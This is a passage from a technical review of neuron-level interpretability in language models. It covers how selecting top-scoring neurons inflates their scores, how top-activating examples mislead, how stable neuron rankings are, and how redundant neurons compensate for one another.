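After choosing the highest-scoring neurons, researchers usually read the passages on which those neurons activate most, so they select extremes twice. Because the neurons were chosen for their high scores, those scores will be lower on new text. Reading only the top passages can make a neuron seem to have one simple meaning when it doesn't.

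### Why top scores fall on new text

A neuron has the same activation every time the model runs on the same prompt, so the noise in a ranking comes mostly from the choice of prompts. A researcher who studies verb agreement with 300 pairs of sentences could have written a different 300, and every neuron would have scored slightly higher or lower. A neuron's observed score is therefore its true score (its average over all the prompts the researcher could have used) plus noise from the prompts chosen.

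Even if every neuron had the same true score, noise would make some score higher than others. The table shows how many standard deviations above the average the highest score would be if the noise followed a bell curve.

| Neurons searched | Highest score, on average | Level that the highest score passes 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 14,336 (one layer of Llama 3.1 8B) | 3.9 | 4.5 |
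| 458,752 (all 32 layers) | 4.7 | 5.2 |

Usually, some of the differences between neurons are real. If the true scores and the noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a neuron's true score is

true score ≈ average + r × (observed score − average)

where *r* is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. If *r* is one half, a neuron observed at 4 probably has a true score of about 2. True scores and noise vary equally in that case, so nothing indicates which of them made the total so high, and the best guess gives each half the credit. On new prompts, the neuron should again score about 2, because the new noise averages zero. About 330 neurons in a layer of 14,336 would score at least that high.

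The correction is small when a neuron's score is far larger than noise could produce. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and a neuron's true score is 20, its observed score will almost always be between 17 and 23. The " an" neuron may be such a case, because it had about as much effect as its whole layer. Overestimated scores are a bigger problem where many neurons have similar effects, as Shilov and colleagues suspect they do in the last two layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

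For some rankings, *r* is close to zero. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, had a language model describe the learned units of sparse autoencoders and scored each description. They repeated the procedure with a different random draw of passages from the same corpus. With OpenAI's scoring method, *r* was about zero, and the ten best units on one draw were no more likely than any others to be among the ten best on the next. When the scoring model only had to tell active passages from inactive ones, *r* was 0.18 in one language model and 0.07 in another. Average scores were fairly stable, so a researcher who checked only the averages would not have noticed that the rankings had changed. These scores measure how easy a unit is to describe, and *r* could be much higher for rankings by activation or effect.

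### Testing a neuron on the data that selected it

A common mistake is to rank all neurons on a set of prompts, keep the top ten and then report their average effect on the same prompts. That average will be large even if every score is noise, because the ranking selects neurons whose scores were raised by noise. Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, or double dipping. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) examined 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals and found it in 57 of them. It did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong, since some claims may not have depended on the affected analysis and some distortions may have been small.

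A study of brain recordings showed how large the distortion from selection can be. People looked at pictures of objects while doing one of two tasks. The researchers first used all the data to select the points in one brain region that responded differently between conditions. They then split the data, trained a simple classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified the task with over 90 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. When the researchers replaced the recordings with random numbers, the results were similar.

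Splitting the data after selecting the points did not help, because the selection had already used the test half. Selecting the points with independent data reduced accuracy to chance for both the random numbers and the task. Accuracy on the type of object fell to about 75 percent, so that effect was real but exaggerated.

Selection also distorts results when the selected units do have an effect. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues created a region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to D. They selected points that responded more to A than to D, then tested for a difference between A and B. The test should have given a false positive in about 5 of 100 runs, but it did so in 20. They warn that the same bias arises when researchers select single neurons.

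Selecting extremes can also make comparisons over time misleading. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who group neurons by their activity before a treatment and then find that the least active group has become more active. Similarly, if researchers select the most active neurons in a base model and then measure them in its chat version on different text, those neurons will tend to look less active even if chat training changed nothing.

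Retesting a selected neuron on new data removes only the errors that vary with the data. If a gradient overestimates a neuron's effect, it will probably do so on new prompts too. If a researcher selected the neuron by its output weights, however, testing it on text is not circular, because that ranking used no text.

### One unit with three meanings

The passages that activate a unit most can share an obvious theme in one dataset that disappears in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. They ran it on more than 600,000 sentences from four sources and looked at the ten sentences from each source that activated each unit most. For unit 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages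 described historical events and began with a date, while those from novels described people taking something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase.

To find out how common this is, the researchers had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top-activating or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the top-activating sets and 14 percent of the random sets. On average, an annotated unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

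Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons why a unit's top ten sentences can mislead. The model represents similar sentences by similar vectors, so if one sentence activates a unit strongly, sentences like it usually do too. The top ten therefore look coherent even if the unit represents nothing in particular. Each source also contains its own kinds of sentences, and a simple classifier could tell which source a sentence came from by its vector. Finally, people tend to see patterns that aren't there.

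Random directions produced patterns 82 percent of the time, about as often as the units did. This is weak evidence about MLP neurons, however, because the units were coordinates of the residual stream after the final layer. The warning about top examples applies more widely, because it depends on how models group similar text and how narrow datasets are.

Examining the whole range of activations gave more consistent results than examining only the highest ones. The researchers divided each unit's activations into five bands and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across them. In any single source, 23 to 30 percent of unit-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. About 1.9 percent showed it in all four sources, which would almost never happen by chance. This suggests that some units had a meaning that held across datasets, but that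 a list of ten sentences was a poor way to find it.

Late neurons that promote one token might be less prone to the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that such a neuron should behave consistently in any context, and that the paper's top examples came from at least two parts of a varied collection of text. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. The argument is stronger for what the neuron does than for what triggers it. A neuron that promotes "line" will do so wherever it activates positively, because its output weights are the same in every dataset. But it could activate after text about queues in one dataset and after text about railways in another, so the top examples from either dataset would show only one of its triggers.

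### Testing OpenAI's descriptions in both directions

A description of a neuron can be wrong because it covers text that doesn't activate the neuron or because it leaves out text that does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), tested OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons for both errors, using a random sample of 300 from the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8.

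To test for the first error, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them in sentences. Only 64 percent activated the neuron. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". To test for the second error, they searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron, and only 50 percent of what they found fit the description. The combined score (F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0.

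OpenAI's scoring method explains how its best descriptions could do so badly. The method used ten passages per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron activates only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", the mistake lowers the score only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the score drops about 0.5 percent of the time. Otherwise, the description can get a perfect score.

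Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers as their descriptions suggest. They took prompts such as "The capital of Canada is" and replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from a prompt about another country. If the neurons carried the location, the model should have named the other country's capital. On most tasks, neurons selected by their description scores had about as much effect as random neurons. The exception was neurons for numbers, which had more effect than random ones but much less than neurons whose activations tracked the relevant tokens.

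The causal result is less damaging than it sounds. The test used descriptions of 27 percent of all the model's neurons, so most of the descriptions were probably poor. A neuron can also respond to place names without helping to retrieve capitals. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, although the " an" neuron had a large effect in a smaller GPT-2.

### Labels from the whole range of activations

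Another way to evaluate a description is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits. This method detects only one of the two errors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that activates only on the three pets.

| Description | Activating images that fit it | Fitting images that activate the neuron | Overlap |
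|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The overlap is the number of images that fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. People who see only images that activate the neuron would rate "animal" as highly as "pet". Of the 18 measures in the study, only five reliably fell when the researchers made a correct description too narrow or too broad. The correlation between the description and the activations was one of the five, but it failed this test when the researchers calculated it on a mixture of top and random inputs, as OpenAI had done.

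Calculating the correlation over all inputs is expensive because someone has to label every input. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which studies image models, labelling every image for a single description would have cost about $600. A small uniform sample doesn't work well either. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, a random sample of 90 images has a 91 percent chance of containing no lizards.

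The researchers solved this with importance sampling. They used an image model that needs little compute to estimate how well each image fits the description, and drew images more often when both the neuron's activation and the estimate were far from average. They then corrected for the unequal chances, so that an image with 30 times the usual chance of selection counted one thirtieth as much. This matched the accuracy of uniform sampling while using about a thirtieth as many labels. Sampling by activation alone reduced the number of labels by less, but didn't require the image model's estimates. A better way of combining ratings from people who made mistakes 13 percent of the time reduced the number of labels by another factor of five.

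With these savings, the researchers could compare five methods of describing neurons on 200 random neurons for $720 instead of an estimated $108,000. The best method had an average correlation of 0.19 and was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations. Two recent methods in which language models write detailed descriptions scored about 0.12, no better than an older, simpler method. The researchers think these two did poorly partly because their descriptions cover only the strongest activations and are too specific for the weaker ones.

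All five correlations were low. Even a correlation of 0.19 means that the description accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in activations, although labelling mistakes and the limit of one concept per neuron would both lower the correlation. The study did not include language models, but the method should work for them too, and a small language model could make the guesses about passages with little compute.

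### Good scores from an untrained network

A high average interpretability score doesn't show that a model has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with copies whose weights were replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both and had a language model describe 100 units from each autoencoder. The language model then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the unit. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest ones.

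The test does measure something, because scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. A random network with ordinary inputs still carries information about which token it is processing, and an autoencoder can learn a unit for one particular token, which is easy to describe. Units from the random networks tended to activate on only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, the range of tokens grew with depth, so counting the different tokens in a unit's top examples would be especially useful in late layers.

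An untrained network is thus a useful baseline for any claim that training produced readable units. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) similarly suggests testing each proposed discovery about the brain against a benchmark model that already includes what researchers know. He estimates that more than 3,000 studies in brain research may have reported known facts as new discoveries.

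The random-network baseline may be less of a problem for neurons than for autoencoders, because an autoencoder can learn whichever units best describe a random network's activations, while the network's own neurons are fixed. Researchers would have to run the comparison to find out.

### What the remedies cost

Researchers can easily use separate data for selection and testing when the data are ordinary text, because they can always run the model on more. With handwritten prompts, splitting the data makes the rankings less precise. Ranking neurons on 150 pairs instead of 300 makes the noise about 1.4 times as large. Cross-validation avoids most of this loss by selecting on four fifths of the pairs, testing on the rest, and doing this five times with a different fifth held out. The researcher has to redo the selection each time, which takes more computation and may give five different lists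 of neurons.

The test text should also come from a different source, because unit 221 would have appeared to respond to songs in both halves of a random split of the Quora questions. Similarly, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng advise against testing a neuron's description on the passages used to write it.

Sampling across the activation range requires more reading. If researchers take five passages from each of ten activation bands, they have 50 to read per neuron instead of ten, and more for a gated neuron with both positive and negative activations. Weak activations are harder to interpret, so descriptions will become longer and their scores will fall. Researchers also need to weight the results by the number of tokens in each band. Otherwise, the strongest 0.1 percent of activations could count as much as the weakest 90 percent.

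Describing one random control neuron for every selected neuron doubles the work. The control should come from the same layer as the selected neuron because activation sizes and readability vary with depth. Using an untrained copy of the model as a control requires running the whole procedure again, but no training.

Reporting how many neurons the researcher searched takes one sentence and may make the result less impressive. Noise alone would produce a top score of at least 4.2 standard deviations about 17 percent of the time in a layer of 14,336 neurons, and almost always in the whole model. The count should include any other layers and ranking methods the researcher tried.

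Real noise rarely follows a bell curve exactly, so it is safer to measure its effect directly. In a study of singular and plural sentences, the researcher could randomly swap the two labels within pairs, recalculate each neuron's difference in activation between the labels, and record the highest score. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how high the top score gets by chance. If the activations are already saved, the model doesn't need to run again.

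### When an extreme example is enough

Selecting extremes is a sensible way to show that something exists. One good example proves that GPT-2 Small contains an entropy neuron, however many neurons the researchers searched to find it. Gerstner and Schütze's case studies also show that OLMo-7B contains the kinds of neurons they describe, even if readers accuse them of cherry-picking. But an existence claim still needs to be tested on new data, because some neuron will rank first even if the scores are pure noise, and a real effect may be smaller in the new data.

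Similarly, top-activating passages can show that a neuron responds strongly to a certain kind of text, but not that it responds to nothing else. The neuron has its largest effects in those passages, which is one argument for reading only them, but whether they account for most of its influence depends on the measure. If a last-layer neuron activates at 20 on 0.1 percent of tokens and at 1 on another 20 percent, the weak activations add ten times as much to the logits in total. KL divergence, however, grows with the square of a small change in the logits, so by that measure the strong activations matter about twice as much as the weak ones. The top passages would still cover only about one in 200 of the tokens on which the neuron is active.

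## Do rankings repeat, and do neurons act alone?

A neuron's rank depends on the prompts, the scoring method and its settings, and the version of the model. If a small change to any of these produces a different list, a study of the top neurons may reflect the researcher's choices more than the model. Rankings also score neurons one at a time, even though several neurons may do the same job. If removing any one of them leaves the model's prediction unchanged, each will look unimportant when tested alone.

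### Good rankings and good classifiers

One way to rank a model's units is to train a simple classifier to detect a property, such as a verb's tense, from their values. The researcher keeps the units the classifier relies on most and reports how accurately the same classifier predicts tense from those units alone. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, identified two problems with this approach. They studied the 768 coordinates of multilingual BERT's residual stream rather than MLP neurons, but both problems could affect neuron rankings too.

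They compared three rankings:

- **Linear:** a classifier gives each coordinate a weight, and the largest weights rank first.
- **Gaussian:** a classifier fits bell curves to the coordinates' values for each label, and the ranking repeatedly adds the coordinate that improves it most.
- **Mean difference:** the coordinates whose average value differs most between the labels rank first, with no classifier involved.

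The first problem is that high accuracy can come from a good ranking or from a good classifier. To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov tested both classifiers with all three rankings, their reverses and a random order, for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, one classifier could do better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own.

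The Gaussian classifier was usually more accurate, partly because it memorised words. Antverg and Belinkov checked this by assigning random labels to words, which a classifier can learn only by memorising them. Testing both rankings with the same classifier gave a clearer comparison. With few coordinates, even the linear classifier did better using the Gaussian ranking than its own, but its own ranking was better with many coordinates.

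The second problem is that a unit can carry information that the model doesn't use. To find out which coordinates the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov shifted the top-ranked ones towards their average values for the other label, with larger shifts for higher-ranked coordinates. A shift succeeded if it changed only the property in question, for example turning "makes" into "made". For the last layer, the table shows the share of predictions that changed this way and the number of coordinates beyond which shifting more brought little improvement.

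| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60 coordinates) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The mean-difference ranking usually did worse than the other two in the classifier tests, but here it did best for both Spanish properties and needed the fewest coordinates for all three. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that it favours coordinates the model uses. However, the test shifted each coordinate in proportion to the difference between the two averages. This gave the ranking an advantage, because it is based on the same difference and so its top coordinates moved furthest.

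Setting coordinates to zero was much less informative. In the middle and last layers, the researchers could zero 200 to 300 of the 768 coordinates without changing the output. Those coordinates may carry no information needed for the task, or the remaining ones may carry the same information. The task was also easy, because the input included the word the model had to predict.

### Changing the settings of one method

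Even a single method can rank neurons differently depending on its settings. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, the October 2026 study of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, checked how much its relevance scores depended on these settings. The table shows how many of the top neurons stayed the same when the settings changed.

| Change to the method | Shared neurons in the top 50 | Shared neurons in the top 1,024 |
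|---|---|---|
| Multiply the gradient by the difference in activation between paired sentences instead of the activation itself | 50 | 944 |
| Let the gradient pass through other MLPs | 42 | 356 |
| Use integrated gradients | 44 | Not reported |

Two lists of 1,024 neurons chosen at random from a model with 131,072 would share about eight, so an overlap of 356 is far above chance. Still, nearly two thirds of the longer list depended on one setting. This is likely because the top neurons score clearly higher than the rest, while many neurons further down have similar scores, so a small change can reorder them.

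The difference between the two long lists mattered little for the study's conclusions. The researchers measured each list's effect by the difference in log probability between verbs such as "is" and "are". Replacing the activations of a list's 1,024 neurons and the main attention heads with their averages removed 98 percent of this difference for one list and 95 percent for the other. The top 16 neurons in each list accounted for just over half of what the full list added to the effect of replacing the heads alone. So the lists shared most of the neurons with large effects and differed mainly in those with small ones.

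The researchers also narrowed the circuit down to 18 neurons and one attention head, starting from 21 candidates. Most candidates came from the neurons with high relevance scores. The researchers picked the few others by hand because their output weights pointed in a direction that represents singular or plural. A neuron that both searches missed could not have entered the circuit. All 18 neurons ranked in the top 35 whether or not the gradient could pass through other MLPs, and integrated gradients gave the same result. These results are weaker support than they would be if the relevance scores had not helped to choose the neurons.

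Rankings from different methods can differ more than rankings from two versions of the same method. *Matryoshka attribution*, from September 2026, compared how methods rank attention heads and whole MLPs. The rankings of heads were largely similar, but the weaker gradient methods ranked MLPs clearly differently from the better-performing methods. The comparison did not cover individual neurons, but it suggests that the choice of method matters more for MLPs than for attention.

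The paper's own method learns a ranking of components by trial and error. At each training step, it picks a random number *k*, keeps roughly the top *k* components, and replaces the values of the others with those from a different prompt. It then adjusts the ranking scores so that the kept components better preserve the model's original behaviour.

For attention heads and whole MLPs, this method worked with a wide range of learning rates and needed no other tuning. For individual neurons, the researchers also had to change a setting in Adam, the algorithm that updates the scores. Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so the score of a neuron with a tiny effect can change as much as the score of one with a large effect. Adding a constant of 0.01 to the divisor reduced this problem.

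The ranking also depends on how *k* is chosen during training. When every value of *k* is equally likely, 90% of training steps keep more than 10% of the components, so training does little to order the top-ranked components correctly. Choosing small values more often produced better small circuits but worse average results across circuit sizes. The best ranking therefore depends on how many neurons the researcher wants to keep.

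### Recovering neurons that researchers already know

Another way to evaluate a ranking is to check whether it finds neurons that earlier work has identified. Shilov and colleagues did this with the known arithmetic neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, using four kinds of question and 256 prompts for each. The table gives the full results.

| Questions | Known neurons | Found in the top 40 | Share |
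|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| Hours | 26 | 20 | 77% |
| Months | 16 | 13 | 81% |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 | 93% |

The share of known neurons found depends partly on the length of the list. A list of 40 has 25 places to spare if there are 15 known neurons, but only 12 if there are 28. The other neurons on the list aren't necessarily mistakes, since they may help process the question or format the answer.

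The gradient may have underestimated the effects of the 11 missing addition neurons, or those neurons may not matter much. Feucht and colleagues selected the known neurons because their output weights aligned with directions that carry the result of the addition, which doesn't show that each neuron has a large effect by itself. Removing the 11 neurons one at a time and then all together would help show which explanation is right. This test would cover only a middle layer, and a score that works there could do worse near the output.

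### New text and later versions of a model

Some rankings stay similar on different text. In layer 7 of multilingual BERT, the Spanish and French lists of the top 100 coordinates for grammatical number, ranked by mean difference, shared 70 coordinates, compared with 13 expected by chance. Gaussian rankings of the same model were rarely consistent between languages. A list that changes between datasets therefore doesn't prove that the model uses different units for each, because the ranking method may be unstable.

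The Pythia-1b circuit, which the researchers had found using phrases like "The guard near the doctors", also kept most of its effect on new sentences. On 80 examples from Wikipedia, replacing the circuit's activations with averages removed 73 percent of the difference between the singular and plural verbs, compared with 78 percent on the original type of sentence.

But the circuit failed when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Eight of the 18 neurons are in the last two layers and act at the token just before the verb. That token was always a noun in the original sentences, so these late neurons may depend on a noun being there. These results show that the 18 neurons still matter on Wikipedia text, but not that a new ranking on that text would select the same ones.

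At each training checkpoint, the study also estimated how many top-ranked neurons at the subject noun were needed to account for at least half of the model's agreement behaviour. In Pythia-1b, the number was 42 at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000, and all 21 had been among the earlier 42. Of those 21, 18 were still in the set at the end of training, at step 143,000.

Most of the ten smaller Pythia models followed a similar pattern, except for two runs in which the training error had jumped. In one, none of the 12 neurons from step 50,000 were in the final set of 30, and in the other, only one of 35 remained. Researchers can often reuse a list of neurons at a later checkpoint, but they should check it first. They can't reuse it for a separately trained copy of the model. About 1.3 percent of neurons in GPT2-medium have a close match in such a copy, and even those are in different positions.

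None of these studies runs the most direct test for late neurons, which would be to rank the MLP neurons of a model's last layers on two collections of text and compare the lists. The closest evidence from Llama 3.1 8B is indirect. Shilov and colleagues report that the groups their method finds depend on the text used to build them, but they left out the last two layers.

### Six neurons that cover for one another

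The six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an" show why a neuron's individual score can mislead. Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which this group had passed their tests and removed every possible combination of the six neurons. Throughout, they also set the other MLP neurons in the same six layers to zero, except for the few "always on" neurons. The table shows how far the prediction moved from the original.

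| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| 14.11888 and 5.3846 only | 0.07 |
| 5.3846 and 12.14182 only | about 0.2 |
| All except 14.11888 and 5.3846 | 0.65 |
| 14.11888 only | 0.68 |
| All except 14.11888, 5.3846 and 12.14182 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one of the six neurons has little effect, even if it is 14.11888, the strongest, because the others make up for it. But 14.11888 can produce most of the group's effect alone, and together with 5.3846 it reproduces the full effect almost exactly. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting" because the neurons contribute unequal amounts to the same result and can partly replace one another.

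The experiment shows that the six neurons can compensate for one another. Whether neurons outside the group could also help is unclear, because most of the other neurons in those layers were already off. But removing all six from the otherwise intact model was also very disruptive, so the rest of the model can't fully replace them.

Another group, of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, copies names from earlier in the text. It is much closer to the output than the "an" group, which is in layers 2 to 14. In one example, a passage mentions a file called Delta.exe and later reaches a point where the name should appear again. The intact model predicts "Delta" with near certainty, but without the group it predicts "location".

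Removing just one of these neurons, 23.6134, raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. For a prediction that was almost certain, a divergence of 7.37 means the probability of the right token falls to about 0.06 percent. Researchers who ranked neurons by removing them one at a time would easily find 23.6134 but miss all six neurons in the "an" group.

The neuron could be critical because it supplies something the other six can't, or because they need its output to activate. Shilov and colleagues expect some groups to carry out successive steps and others to add the same signal repeatedly. They published these tests for only four groups, too few to tell which arrangement is more common or whether either is especially common in late layers.

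### Why scores for single neurons miss shared work

Suppose the log-odds that the next word begins with a vowel are −3 without neurons A and B, and each neuron adds 6.

| Neurons active | Log-odds | Probability of a vowel | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9 | 99.99% | 0 |
| One | 3 | 95.3% | 0.05 |
| Neither | −3 | 4.7% | 3.05 |

Removing either neuron alone gives it a score of 0.05. The two scores add up to 0.10, but removing both neurons changes the prediction by 3.05. A's score also depends on whether B is active. If B were inactive on another prompt, removing A would give a score of 2.7, even though A added the same 6 to the log-odds.

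A gradient can do even worse, because the curve is nearly flat when the model is almost certain. Activation times gradient gives A and B scores of only about 0.0007 each. Near-certainty doesn't change the order of the neurons on one prompt, but it affects an average over many prompts. Prompts on which several neurons make the model certain contribute almost nothing to that average, so a neuron that mostly acts with others can rank below one that mostly acts alone.

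Measuring effects in log-odds solves the problem in this example, because removing either neuron lowers the log-odds by 6, but it doesn't help when the redundancy arises inside the model. Suppose A and B both activate neuron E in a later layer, and either one is enough to bring E to its full activation. Removing A or B alone then leaves E's output and the log-odds unchanged. If E's activation has levelled off, the gradient through E is also close to zero for both neurons.

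A backup neuron causes a different error. If neuron D becomes active only when A is missing and then adds the same amount to the log-odds, removing A doesn't change the log-odds. A gradient that can't pass through later MLPs still attributes the full amount to A, because it leaves out D's response. Both results are correct, but removing A measures how hard it is to replace, while the gradient estimates how much it contributes when the model runs normally.

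In the last layer, there are no later neurons to change their output when one is removed, and the neurons' contributions to the logits add together, apart from small changes in the scale *s*. Almost all the redundancy there comes from the final softmax, as with A and B in the table. Researchers can therefore avoid most of the problem by measuring log-odds instead of probabilities or KL divergence. For earlier layers, they need to remove neurons in combination.

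The Shapley value is a fairer score for neurons with overlapping roles. It is a neuron's average effect over every order in which the neurons in the group could be removed. In the example, removing either neuron first has an effect of 0.05 and then removing the other has an effect of 3.00, so each scores about 1.5. Shilov and colleagues could test every combination of six neurons because there are only 64. The number doubles with each additional neuron, so researchers can only sample removal orders for a whole layer.

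Redundancy also affects how researchers interpret a finished circuit. The Pythia-1b study cut 21 candidates to 18 neurons by repeatedly dropping the neuron whose removal made the least difference. If two neurons can replace each other, this procedure may drop one and then keep the other, which is essential once the first is gone. The dropped neuron may be just as capable. A small circuit is therefore often one of several that would work, and a neuron's absence from it is weak evidence that the neuron doesn't matter.

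### Experiments that would settle the two questions

To test whether rankings of late neurons repeat, a researcher could list the top 50 neurons in each of layers 30 and 31 of Llama 3.1 8B, using two separate samples of encyclopedia articles and two of computer code. Two random lists of 50 neurons from the same layer would almost never share more than one. Comparing the two lists from the same kind of text would show how much the choice of prompts matters. If those lists shared 45 neurons but lists from different kinds of text shared only 20, which neurons are important would depend on the kind of text. If lists from the same kind of text also shared only 20, the ranking would need more prompts.

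The researcher could repeat this with rankings by activation, activation times gradient and measured effect to see which is most stable. A stable ranking could still be consistently wrong, so each list would also need a causal test. For example, the researcher could separately remove the group of neurons chosen on articles and the group chosen on code, then compare the effects on new articles. If removing either group had similar effects, the disagreement between the lists would matter little.

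To find out how often neurons act alone, the researcher could remove the top 50 neurons in layer 30 one at a time and then in pairs, which takes 1,275 runs per prompt. Pairs whose joint effect on the log-odds is larger than the sum of their separate effects are partly redundant. Testing only pairs would miss some redundancy, since removing the two strongest neurons in the "an" group left most of the group's effect. The researcher would also need to remove larger random sets. Some of those sets should include neurons outside the top 50, because layer 30 has so many of them and some might act as backups.

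Smaller experiments could test how neurons interact within the groups that Shilov and colleagues found. Recording log-odds for all 64 combinations of the "an" neurons would show whether their contributions add up and only look redundant because the model becomes certain. For the copying group, a researcher could remove 23.6134 while holding the other six neurons at their normal activations. If the model could then copy the name again, the neuron mattered because it activated the others. If it still couldn't, the neuron must supply something that the other six don't.
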